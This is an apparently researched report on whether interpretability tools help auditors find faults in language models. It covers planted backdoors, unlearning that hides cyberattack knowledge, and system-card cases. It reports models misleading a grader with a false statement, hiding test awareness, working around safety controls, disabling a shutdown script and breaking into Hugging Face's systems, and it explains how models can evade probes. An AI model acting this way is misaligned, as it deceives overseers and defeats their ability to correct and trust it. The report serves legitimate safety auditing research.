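Whatever the fault, the auditor needs some way to decide which of several hundred thousand neurons to look at first. A simple ranking would run both models on the same text and calculate, for each neuron $i$,

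$$\text{change}_i = \frac{|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{new}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{old}}|}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's average activation and $\sigma_i$ is how much its activation usually varies in the original model. The division stops naturally loud neurons from filling the top of the list. Suppose that one neuron's average rises from 20 to 22 and its usual variation is 10, while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and its usual variation is 0.2. The first has moved further, but it scores only 0.2, and the second scores 4.

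A ranking like this would suit emergent misalignment, because the model responds differently to many kinds of text. It could easily miss a backdoor, because the neurons that respond to the trigger may look the same in both models if the trigger never appears in the sample. Comparing the neurons' weights avoids this problem, since the weights have changed whether or not anyone has found the trigger. The auditor still has to work out what each changed neuron now does.

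Subliminal learning gives the strongest reason to look inside a model. Searching the training data, which worked so well in the auditing game, would be useless because an auditor would find only lists of numbers. The reason is weaker for emergent misalignment, since a few ordinary conversations may be enough to show that something is wrong. In that case, examining neurons would have to reveal something more, such as the cause.

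In all three cases, interpreting neurons also has to be weighed against simpler ways of comparing two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed one that needs no neurons, features or descriptions. They ran the original and finetuned models on random text, subtracted one model's internal states from the other's, and averaged the differences over the first few tokens. When they steered the finetuned model with this average difference, it began to write text much like its finetuning data, although the random text was unrelated to that data.

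The finetuned models included examples of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the subject of the finetuning much better than agents that could only question the model. Anyone who claims a neuron-by-neuron comparison is worth the trouble should therefore test it against both this single subtraction and an auditor who can only question the model. The neuron comparison might still do better by being more specific. The subtraction can suggest that a model was finetuned on medical text, but an auditor may also want to know whether the model now gives bad advice on purpose.

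### Knowledge that was hidden and not removed

Shone and Dunlap's second case study concerns an unintended fault. Unlearning techniques are meant to make a trained model forget something, such as information that would help a criminal, without damaging its other abilities. Companies may also want to use them to delete trade secrets or personal data. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that other people had put through unlearning to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks.

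According to the news site Infobae, the researchers used WMDP-cyber, a standard test with 1,987 multiple-choice questions. By the usual measure, the unlearning had worked, because the models' accuracy had fallen towards the level of guessing while their general performance had held up.

Shone and Dunlap then measured the models in another way, by comparing the probability that a model gives to the text of each possible answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

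$$P(\text{answer}) = p(t_1) \times p(t_2) \times \dots \times p(t_k)$$

For a harmless example of how the two measures can differ, suppose someone has tried to make a model forget astronomy, and it now picks a letter at random when asked which planet is closest to the Sun. It might still give "Mercury" a probability of 2%, "Venus" 1%, and "Mars" and "Jupiter" less. These are all low because the model is more likely to write something else, but the correct answer still ranks first among the four.

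In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on more than half of the questions that the original model had got right. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that had forgotten the material would be expected to rank the correct one first about a quarter of the time. Over hundreds of questions, luck could not explain the difference.

Another explanation is harder to rule out. A model with no training on the subject may sometimes choose the correct answer because its wording is more plausible than that of the others. The original model may also have got some answers right this way, and those questions would be among the ones counted. The ideal null model would be trained from the start without any text on cybersecurity. If it ranked the correct answer first on 35% of the same questions, the baseline would be 35%.

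The finding that 14 of 23 models kept the knowledge came from the models' outputs and did not require examining their neurons. Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities could have made the same comparison. Sondej and Yang (2025) had stated the general conclusion a year earlier, writing in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that current unlearning techniques consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge.

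Examining the neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden. Infobae reports that the unlearning techniques that score best on the standard test work rather like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity but remain weak on other text. They add so much noise to the model's internal state that the model can no longer produce the answer.

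An example with invented numbers shows why this is effective. Suppose the correct answer leads the others by 2 points in the model's internal scores, and a group of neurons normally shifts these scores by about 0.2, so the correct answer still scores highest. If the neurons fire 50 times as strongly, they shift the scores by about 10 points, and the 2-point lead no longer determines the answer, even though whatever produced it is still in the network.

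With other techniques, the model instead appears to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage also affects text about other subjects. Output probabilities alone could hardly have distinguished the two mechanisms, because both lead to wrong answers on the test.

Shone and Dunlap also tested the explanation by restoring a small group of altered neurons to their original state in some of the models. Those models recovered answers they had lost, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes the recovery as partial and puts the group at a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000, or roughly one in 10,000.

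The random neurons are an important control because they show that the effect depended on which neurons the researchers restored. However, the restored numbers came from the original model, so they could have carried the missing knowledge back with them. This seems unlikely, because a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, and a few dozen would have had to hold the answers to a large number of questions. Measuring the output probabilities also avoids this problem, since it put nothing back into the models, so the two results together make a better case than either would alone.

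This result would give a developer good reason not to publish the weights of an unlearned model, but she could have learned the same thing from the output probabilities with much less work. By the report's definition, the insight is therefore the narrower claim that a few neurons can hide the knowledge without removing it. That claim bears on which techniques to trust, and it would have been hard to establish without examining the model's internals.

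It also suggests that the standard test favors the wrong techniques. A technique scores well if it ruins a model's answers on one subject and leaves everything else alone, so a noisy switch that responds to that subject scores well. Real erasure might score worse, because knowledge about attacks is connected with knowledge about defending computers and writing ordinary software, and removing it could damage those too.

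Shone and Dunlap tested public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, and did not investigate whether any of the 14 could help someone carry out an attack. Ranking the right answer first among four is much easier than explaining how to do something. The result also does not prove that complete removal is impossible for every model.

Shone and Dunlap suggest keeping dangerous information separate from the start of a model's training. Anthropic has tried this with a method called GRAM, which stores what the model learns about each sensitive subject in a separate module. In one experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on it, with no loss of general performance. The method was also about as resistant as data filtering to attempts to restore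 the knowledge through further training. If the method works as well in larger models, developers could control what a model can do without finding the relevant neurons afterwards.

### Repairing small networks from their weights

Repairing a fault is stronger evidence of understanding than only naming it, because a wrong diagnosis usually leads to a repair that doesn't work. In an MIT preprint from autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra diagnosed and repaired small neural networks from their weights.

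Activations show what a network does only on text that someone has run through it, but the weights also determine how it will respond to a trigger that nobody has tried. An AI system that could read weights well might therefore find a backdoor without guessing the phrase that triggers it.

Language models are much harder to audit than small networks, though. A network with 50 neurons has only 1,225 pairs of neurons, few enough to check one by one, but a language model has far too many. Small networks also tend to have a definite task, so it is clear what a correct repair would be, whereas nobody can write down the correct output of a chat model for every possible message.

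The simplest alternative to repairing a faulty network by reading its weights is to retrain it on correct examples, which requires no diagnosis. Reading the weights is most valuable when no one has the right examples or when no one yet knows that anything is wrong.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Minder and colleagues give the best evidence for this. Their simple subtraction worked because finetuning on a narrow subject leaves a strong bias in a model's internal state, even on unrelated text. They suspect the model has been overtrained on a small amount of similar data. When they mixed ordinary text into the finetuning data, most of the bias disappeared.

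Companies finetune commercial models on large and varied data, so the faults in those models may leave much fainter traces. An auditor who finds every planted fault in a set of narrowly finetuned models might only have learned to recognise narrow finetuning. The remedy that Minder and colleagues found could also improve the tests, because researchers can make their model organisms more realistic by mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data.

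The auditing game has a similar weakness. Its model was trained on documents that named its fault and described its history, so a tool could find the phrase "reward-model bias" in the training data, or an NLA could write it down. A model that drifted into flattering its users might have no phrase for that behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its own trigger, even when other methods can detect it. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets its own results cautiously.

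Natural faults are not always harder to find than planted ones, however. Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its motive, but nothing had trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery, and people noticed it without special tools. The unlearned models are perhaps the most realistic cases here, because their developers were trying to remove knowledge, not to test auditors. Even so, the standard test missed the fault.

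As a blind test becomes better known, auditors are also more likely to know the answer in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it was not aware of the original auditing game. Newer models' training data may include descriptions of the game, the chocolate recipes and the imaginary Oxford study. Outsiders can test their own tools on an open-source replication of the faulty model, listed on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, but they will need to plant new faults if they want the test to be blind.

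## What interpretability contributed to audits of released models

Companies auditing their own models have to find faults that nobody deliberately planted, and most public evidence on this comes from their own case reports. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model, which reports the tests it ran before release. Several of these cards, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 2025, describe what researchers saw inside the model.

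Case reports have weaknesses as evidence. The developer chooses which cases to publish and seldom lists what it looked for and didn't find. There is no control group, because no second team investigates the same problem without the tool. If a team examined a model's internals on 500 puzzling transcripts and got a useful lead from five, an article about those five could be accurate and still make the tool seem more useful than it is. A case report can show that a method worked once, if someone confirmed the result by other means, but not how often it works.

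### Three puzzles in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Before the model's release in February 2026, Anthropic's auditors investigated with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that writes a short text about a model's whole internal state at one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the texts repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian. In one conversation, this idea appeared at tokens before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they checked, each with a different language, the texts named the language of the model's answer well before the model wrote in it.

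The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found matching examples.

This is the most convincing case from the audit, because the faulty data exists whether or not NLAs are reliable. It also gave the developers something they could repair. But a simple language detector could have found the mismatched pairs once somebody thought to look for them. The idea to look came from the NLA, but a Russian answer to an English question is already quite a strong hint. It is hard to say how much the NLA helped, since nobody gave the same transcripts to an auditor without one.

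The second puzzle was a possible case of deception. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's texts, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

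They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The graph is good evidence that the model calculated the answer in advance. The conclusion about planning is weaker because it relies on something being absent from the earlier texts, and NLAs leave out a lot.

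The third puzzle was that, during training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 and then wrote 48. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem, which suggested that the model had memorised the answer. The training process had rewarded 48 by mistake. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the team suspected wrong labels before it examined the model's internals. Comparing the label with the correct answer could have revealed the error with much less work.

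### Unspoken signs that a model has recognised a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes the test less informative. Models sometimes write that they might be in a test, but they may also represent this internally without writing it. In that case, only examining their internals could reveal it directly.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is having an affair and is going to shut it down. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation might be artificial. But the NLA's text included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

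Nobody can check a sentence like this against what the model really believed. The researchers therefore changed things that ought to make a model more or less likely to suspect a test, and watched whether the NLA's output changed in the same direction:

- They compared transcripts from tests with transcripts from ordinary use.
- They steered the model towards or away from an internal direction associated with being tested.
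- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like requests from real users.

The results changed in the predicted direction in all three experiments, although several differences in the last one were small enough to be noise. On 10 of 16 tests, the NLA found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never stated any suspicion. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the NLA found such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test.

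These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of the 50 texts. If the grader wrongly flags a share $p$ of texts, and its mistakes are independent, the share of innocent responses that it flags is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

If the grader wrongly flags one text in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of innocent responses. If it wrongly flags one in 100, it would flag about 39%. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. If the other 3% were all false alarms, the grader would flag 78% of innocent responses.

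The comparison with ordinary use is therefore much more informative than the agreement figure. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts in which Anthropic staff used Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing tests. That is a false alarm rate of around 4%, but with so few transcripts the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. If the NLA flags 6% of transcripts on a test, that rate is hard to tell apart from the rate in ordinary use, while 26% is clearly higher.

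Two measurements of Opus 4.6 on the blackmail test also conflict. The NLA showed signs of suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But the "activation oracle" measurement in the system card also used 50 random tokens, and it found very high rates of unspoken awareness, often in transcripts where the model had written nothing about a test. Sampling alone therefore can't explain the difference. An activation oracle is usually a model trained to answer questions about an internal state, and the question may suggest an answer. The versions of the test and the graders may also have differed. Neither percentage means much on its own until somebody works out which measurement is more accurate.

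A simpler method would be to show the model its transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the model might notice clues it had missed the first time, or might lie. They also accept that a probe could work. The two risks they raise are reasonable arguments for looking inside the model, but not for choosing an NLA over a probe, which takes far less compute to run.

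Later work has made NLAs somewhat more dependable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended them to use several layers and tokens at once and reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks, so a developer can't assume the most heavily trained version is the best for auditing.

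### Does the suspicion change what the model does?

Anthropic tested this in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of testing. Researchers recorded the model's internal state after pairs of prompts, one about an AI being tested and one about an AI having an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one state from the other. They then steered the model away from the resulting direction during a large set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

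Misbehaviour increased moderately. The model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it and with harmful instructions from the companies deploying it. It behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5 without steering, but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects, so the change wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. Three other directions that were also meant to capture tests or fiction had little effect, so the result can depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

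Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might help with misuse more often in real use than its tests implied. It also offered a more innocent explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, and it could do this with real users too. In that case, suppressing the direction would remove a useful defence as well as any good behaviour the model shows only when it thinks it is being tested.

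The card also reports tests that found nothing, which is unusual for a case report. When the researchers suppressed the same directions, the model still almost never resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or flattered users. Its scores on two sets of biology questions also stayed the same, so the researchers found no sign that it was hiding its abilities there. The reported increase is more believable because readers can see which tests did not produce one.

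### What the system cards report

Anthropic's other cards cover similar questions. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, researchers built an automated system that sampled training transcripts and monitored SAE features for concepts such as deception and cheating, according to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card. They also used an NLA on a script that the model wrote during training. The instructions banned macros, a kind of shortcut, but the model used one and added a line stating that it had not. The macro and the false statement were visible in the script. The NLA's texts added a motive by describing the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

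| Model | Question | What researchers read | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | What changed during training? | Features | A dramatic rise in awareness of tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | What changed during training? | Features | Nothing especially worrying |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Does it behave worse if it doesn't suspect a test? | A direction from contrasting prompts, similar to a probe | Somewhat worse on misuse, little change elsewhere |
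| Claude Opus 4.6 | Why did it answer in Russian? | Texts about the whole state | Faulty training data |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Why did it ignore the tool's result? | Texts about the whole state, then features | It had already calculated an answer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | How often does it recognise a test? | A probe | 8–17% of the time |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Why did it make a false statement in its script? | Texts about the whole state | To mislead a grader |

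The figure of 8–17% comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten. Another page of the online summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, gives about 29% for transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The two figures may cover different transcripts or methods, but they would give readers quite different ideas of the model.

Single neurons hardly appear in this work, and none of the findings in the table came from reading one. Their usefulness in real audits is therefore still undemonstrated, but this isn't evidence that they would have done worse. Anthropic published these cards before the papers that revived interest in neurons came out in October and November 2026.

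The findings also seem to have had little influence on release decisions. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. Five first answered that it could, or soon would, but changed or clarified their answers when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, which Rathod (2026), a blogger who analysed its card, attributes to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review of that model before staff could use it as an agent, and its interpretability team was among the reviewers. According to *Section 4a*, the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found by monitoring the model in internal use.

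Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, devotes about four of its more than 200 pages to analysis of the models' internals, in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Researchers use this analysis largely to check whether they can trust their other tests. That is a sensible use for tools that can't yet find most faults by themselves, but it falls far short of certifying a model as safe by listing its parts.

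Developers can respond to a finding by removing faulty training data, as in the Russian case, without making the tool that found it less effective. Training a model to avoid suspicious internal states is riskier. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a model punished whenever a probe detects a concept can end up representing that concept where the probe doesn't detect it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same worry about NLAs. The model would still have the fault, but the developer's tools would no longer show it.

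### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI's best-known finding of this kind came from an experiment, not a pre-release audit. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow finetuning can cause. They trained an SAE on GPT-4o's internal states and looked for features that became more active after the finetuning. One fired most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original model towards this feature produced misbehaviour, and steering a finetuned model away from it reduced the misbehaviour.

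The steering results make this much stronger evidence than a label would be, and they suggest why a little bad advice can have such wide effects. The finetuning seems to strengthen a type of character that the model had already learned from its earlier training text. But there was also a clue that was easier to find, because some reasoning models finetuned in this way explicitly mentioned having a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. Repairing the model didn't require the feature either, since further training on a few hundred good examples was enough.

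The researchers suggested that features like this could give an early warning during training. To rely on that warning, a company would need to know how often harmless finetuning triggers it, for instance when a customer trains a model to write dialogue for villains.

### How investigators explained the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

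Hugging Face's staff rebuilt a timeline of the attack from about 17,600 logged events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they had help reading the logs from GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that they ran on their own computers. Hugging Face can't have found the attack by reading the attacking model's internals, because it didn't know which model was attacking.

OpenAI, by contrast, could examine its own models, but it did not need better interpretability to notice the warning signs it missed, because they were visible in the models' behaviour. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report mentions unexpected behaviour by agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs of this kind and failed to act on others.

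These accounts of how the behaviour came to light are based on records of what the agents did. They don't mention the models' internals, though OpenAI may still have examined them. Investigators also have a practical reason to start with the logs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators would first have to know roughly where to look, and they could learn that only from the logs.

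The problems Anthropic disclosed in September were found in similar ways. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, and an outside tester saw the model read files it should not have been able to reach. The card's summary includes no findings from the model's internals. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests.

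Examining the model's internals might have helped more with the question of intent. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Logs of its actions can support that. Fortune's article went further and stated that the AI didn't know it was hacking, but logs can't establish what the model represented while it acted.

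Anthropic had addressed almost the same question a month before the attack, in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. The company reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions about what was off limits might have stopped OpenAI's agents if they lacked this awareness, but might not have if they had it.

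## Designing a test that separates insight from annotation

A planned experiment can show how often interpretability helps, which case reports can't. It would test whether auditors who have descriptions of a model's neurons judge its safety better than auditors who spend the same amount of money without them. Researchers have already worked out most of what such an experiment needs.

### Measuring interpretability by tasks

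Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made an early case for this kind of test in his 12-post blog series, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He saw a large gap between the amount of interpretability research and its use in engineering, and asked whether the field should have produced more helpful tools for real problems. His own benchmark, which he discussed in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, tested whether some of these tools could find planted backdoors, also called trojans.

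Sharkey and colleagues later judged understanding by how well it served prediction and practical goals. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this idea into a working method. Researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, such as finding hidden aims in future models. They then choose a proxy task they can measure today, where success would be evidence of progress toward the goal.

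The DeepMind team based its argument partly on its own disappointment with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 working on them, measuring progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct a model's internal state. It came to think it had learned far more from practical tasks, on which SAEs often did poorly.

One example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had built the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this case to argue for trying simple methods first.

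In another investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team didn't need the model's internals to investigate this. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the model that shutdown did, it always complied.

A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every model that lies competently.

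### Would this have stopped basic science?

One reader of the DeepMind essay asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. If important discoveries are this hard to foresee, a field that demands early usefulness may abandon the best ones.

The essay contains some evidence for this. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during research. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Another project, on the "Assistant" character that chat models adopt, ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it led to anything measurable.

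The DeepMind team partly accepts the objection and says its members disagree about how valuable undirected work is. It replies that too many researchers already prefer such work, and that curiosity can keep someone on a fruitless project for months. It suggests pausing after about two weeks to look for a prediction to test, then deciding deliberately whether to continue. That pause might have made the Assistant project harder to defend, though it would not have ended the project automatically.

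*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and a good score at the same time, because the score becomes their main goal.

Both objections are about how to choose research projects, and they apply much less to testing a claim someone has already made. Anyone who says that a catalogue of neurons will make models safer is predicting what auditors can do with it. Testing that prediction doesn't stop anyone from studying neurons out of curiosity. If the descriptions available in 2026 failed the test, better ones might still pass it later.

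### Deciding what counts as a correct finding

Before the audits begin, the organisers have to decide how they will mark the reports. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why this is harder than it sounds. They study explanations that credit parts of a model's input, not neurons, and show that common measures of accuracy can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They write each measure in one form:

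$$\text{faithfulness} = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which comparisons to make, $\ell$ scores the model's response in each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging them. The measures disagree because their designers made these choices differently. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose has to justify the choices.

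Their example is a bank that must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for its decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to each factor, so a letter giving the top two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the joint factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the bank had her credit use wrong, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

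Neurons raise the same difficulty. If two neurons cause a fault only when both fire, switching off either one stops it. A developer who wants to remove the fault can accept either neuron as the answer, but a developer who wants an alarm for it needs to monitor both. In an audit, the organisers can avoid much of this difficulty by grading the report on its claims about the model's behaviour. The DeepMind team likewise recommends that researchers validate findings with measures that don't depend on interpretability, such as whether the model blackmails people more often.

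### Hidden faults and recorded predictions

Most steps in the following protocol have precedents, but their combination is this report's own proposal. The first step is a blind search for planted faults, as in the 2025 auditing game.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of models for this. Each of its 56 models was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model.

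Models were much easier to audit when researchers had planted a behaviour using documents that described it rather than example conversations. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents. On those trained on conversations, its advantage was modest and largely disappeared after stronger training against confession. A fair test should therefore include both kinds of model, with ordinary text mixed into the training data to make the planted behaviours harder to spot.

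Sheshadri and colleagues also let the auditor make ten guesses and counted a run as a success if any of them was right. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours and picked ten at random would succeed 71% of the time. A new test should allow only one final answer, and it needs new faults because the list is now public.

The auditor should then predict in writing what the model will do in specific new cases before anyone runs it on them. She might write that the model will endorse a false medical claim in at least half of its replies if the user claims to be a doctor, and in almost none otherwise. A vague report that the model "has problems with authority" would not support such a precise prediction. The DeepMind team counts any prediction that could turn out false as a proxy task, provided the underlying question matters for safety.

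In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated a similar test for behaviours that nobody had planted. Their software collects 30 replies to each prompt, looks for something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one reply.

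From experiments like this, the researchers built a prediction task. An agent read the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. A change of at least 50 percentage points counted as a yes, and a change of at most 15 points counted as a no. Some agents could also consult SAE features with descriptions, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, and this was true of agents from each of three companies.

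Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' descriptions often included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The autoencoder's texts included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. This is a serious limitation, because an auditor can learn from an annotated feature that a concept is present without learning whether it affects the model's behaviour. However, the test did not include neurons, and the agents could read the model's internals but not change them. Auditors in the proposed test should be free to switch neurons off, as long as they record their predictions before running the new cases.

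### Giving every auditor the same budget

Descriptions may appear to help only because the auditors who have them also get more information in other ways. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this the elicitation confounder. If an auditor could have learned the model's rule by asking the right questions, better performance with an internal tool doesn't prove that the tool revealed anything new.

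Researchers finetuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. When asked for their reasons, some models gave the true ones, some had no training in giving reasons, and some confidently gave false ones. Each auditing agent saw the same ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions. When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. For the other models, methods that measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with text descriptions gave no reliable benefit.

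Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal auditor:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I}$$

where $I$ is the information the tool adds about the model's answer, beyond everything the auditor already has. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the descriptions only repeat what the conversations reveal, $I$ is zero and an ideal auditor gains nothing. A real auditor might still benefit from having the information put more clearly.

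The proposed test should match total spending, which is stricter than matching the number of questions. In *AuditBench*, each agent could write 25,000 tokens, but the output of its tools didn't count. An auditor with descriptions could therefore read a great deal for free. Money matters because an auditor without descriptions can spend it on trying again. If one audit succeeds 30% of the time, two independent audits include at least one success

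$$1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$$

or 51% of the time. Descriptions that raise success from 30% to 50% but double the cost are therefore no better than a second attempt, if someone can tell which report is right. The recorded predictions help with that.

### Shuffling the descriptions

A third group of auditors should receive the same descriptions assigned to the wrong neurons. This control is this report's own proposal, since nobody appears to have used one like it with neuron descriptions in an audit. It is needed because reading "flattery", "bribes" and "text that reads like a test" could give an auditor ideas to try, even if the neurons had nothing to do with those subjects.

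Other studies have used related controls. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared explanations of image models trained on true labels with explanations of models trained on shuffled labels. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) gave language models that write software tests either real feedback or a placebo of the same form, with its contents randomly reassigned. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used placebo explanations of energy forecasts. The real explanations made language-model judges more confident but did not make them more accurate on any of five tasks. The placebo control showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, not its content.

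A shuffled catalogue is a better control than random words because it comes from the same process as the real one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compared similar controls in a small Llama model. Removing an internal direction for a particular cue had a much larger effect than removing a random direction, but removing a direction built by the same procedure from scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

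Software should swap descriptions only between neurons in the same layer that fire about equally often and have descriptions with similar lengths and scores. Each neuron should keep its wrong description throughout an audit, because a description that changed would reveal the swap. Different audits should use different shuffles, in case one is unusually helpful.

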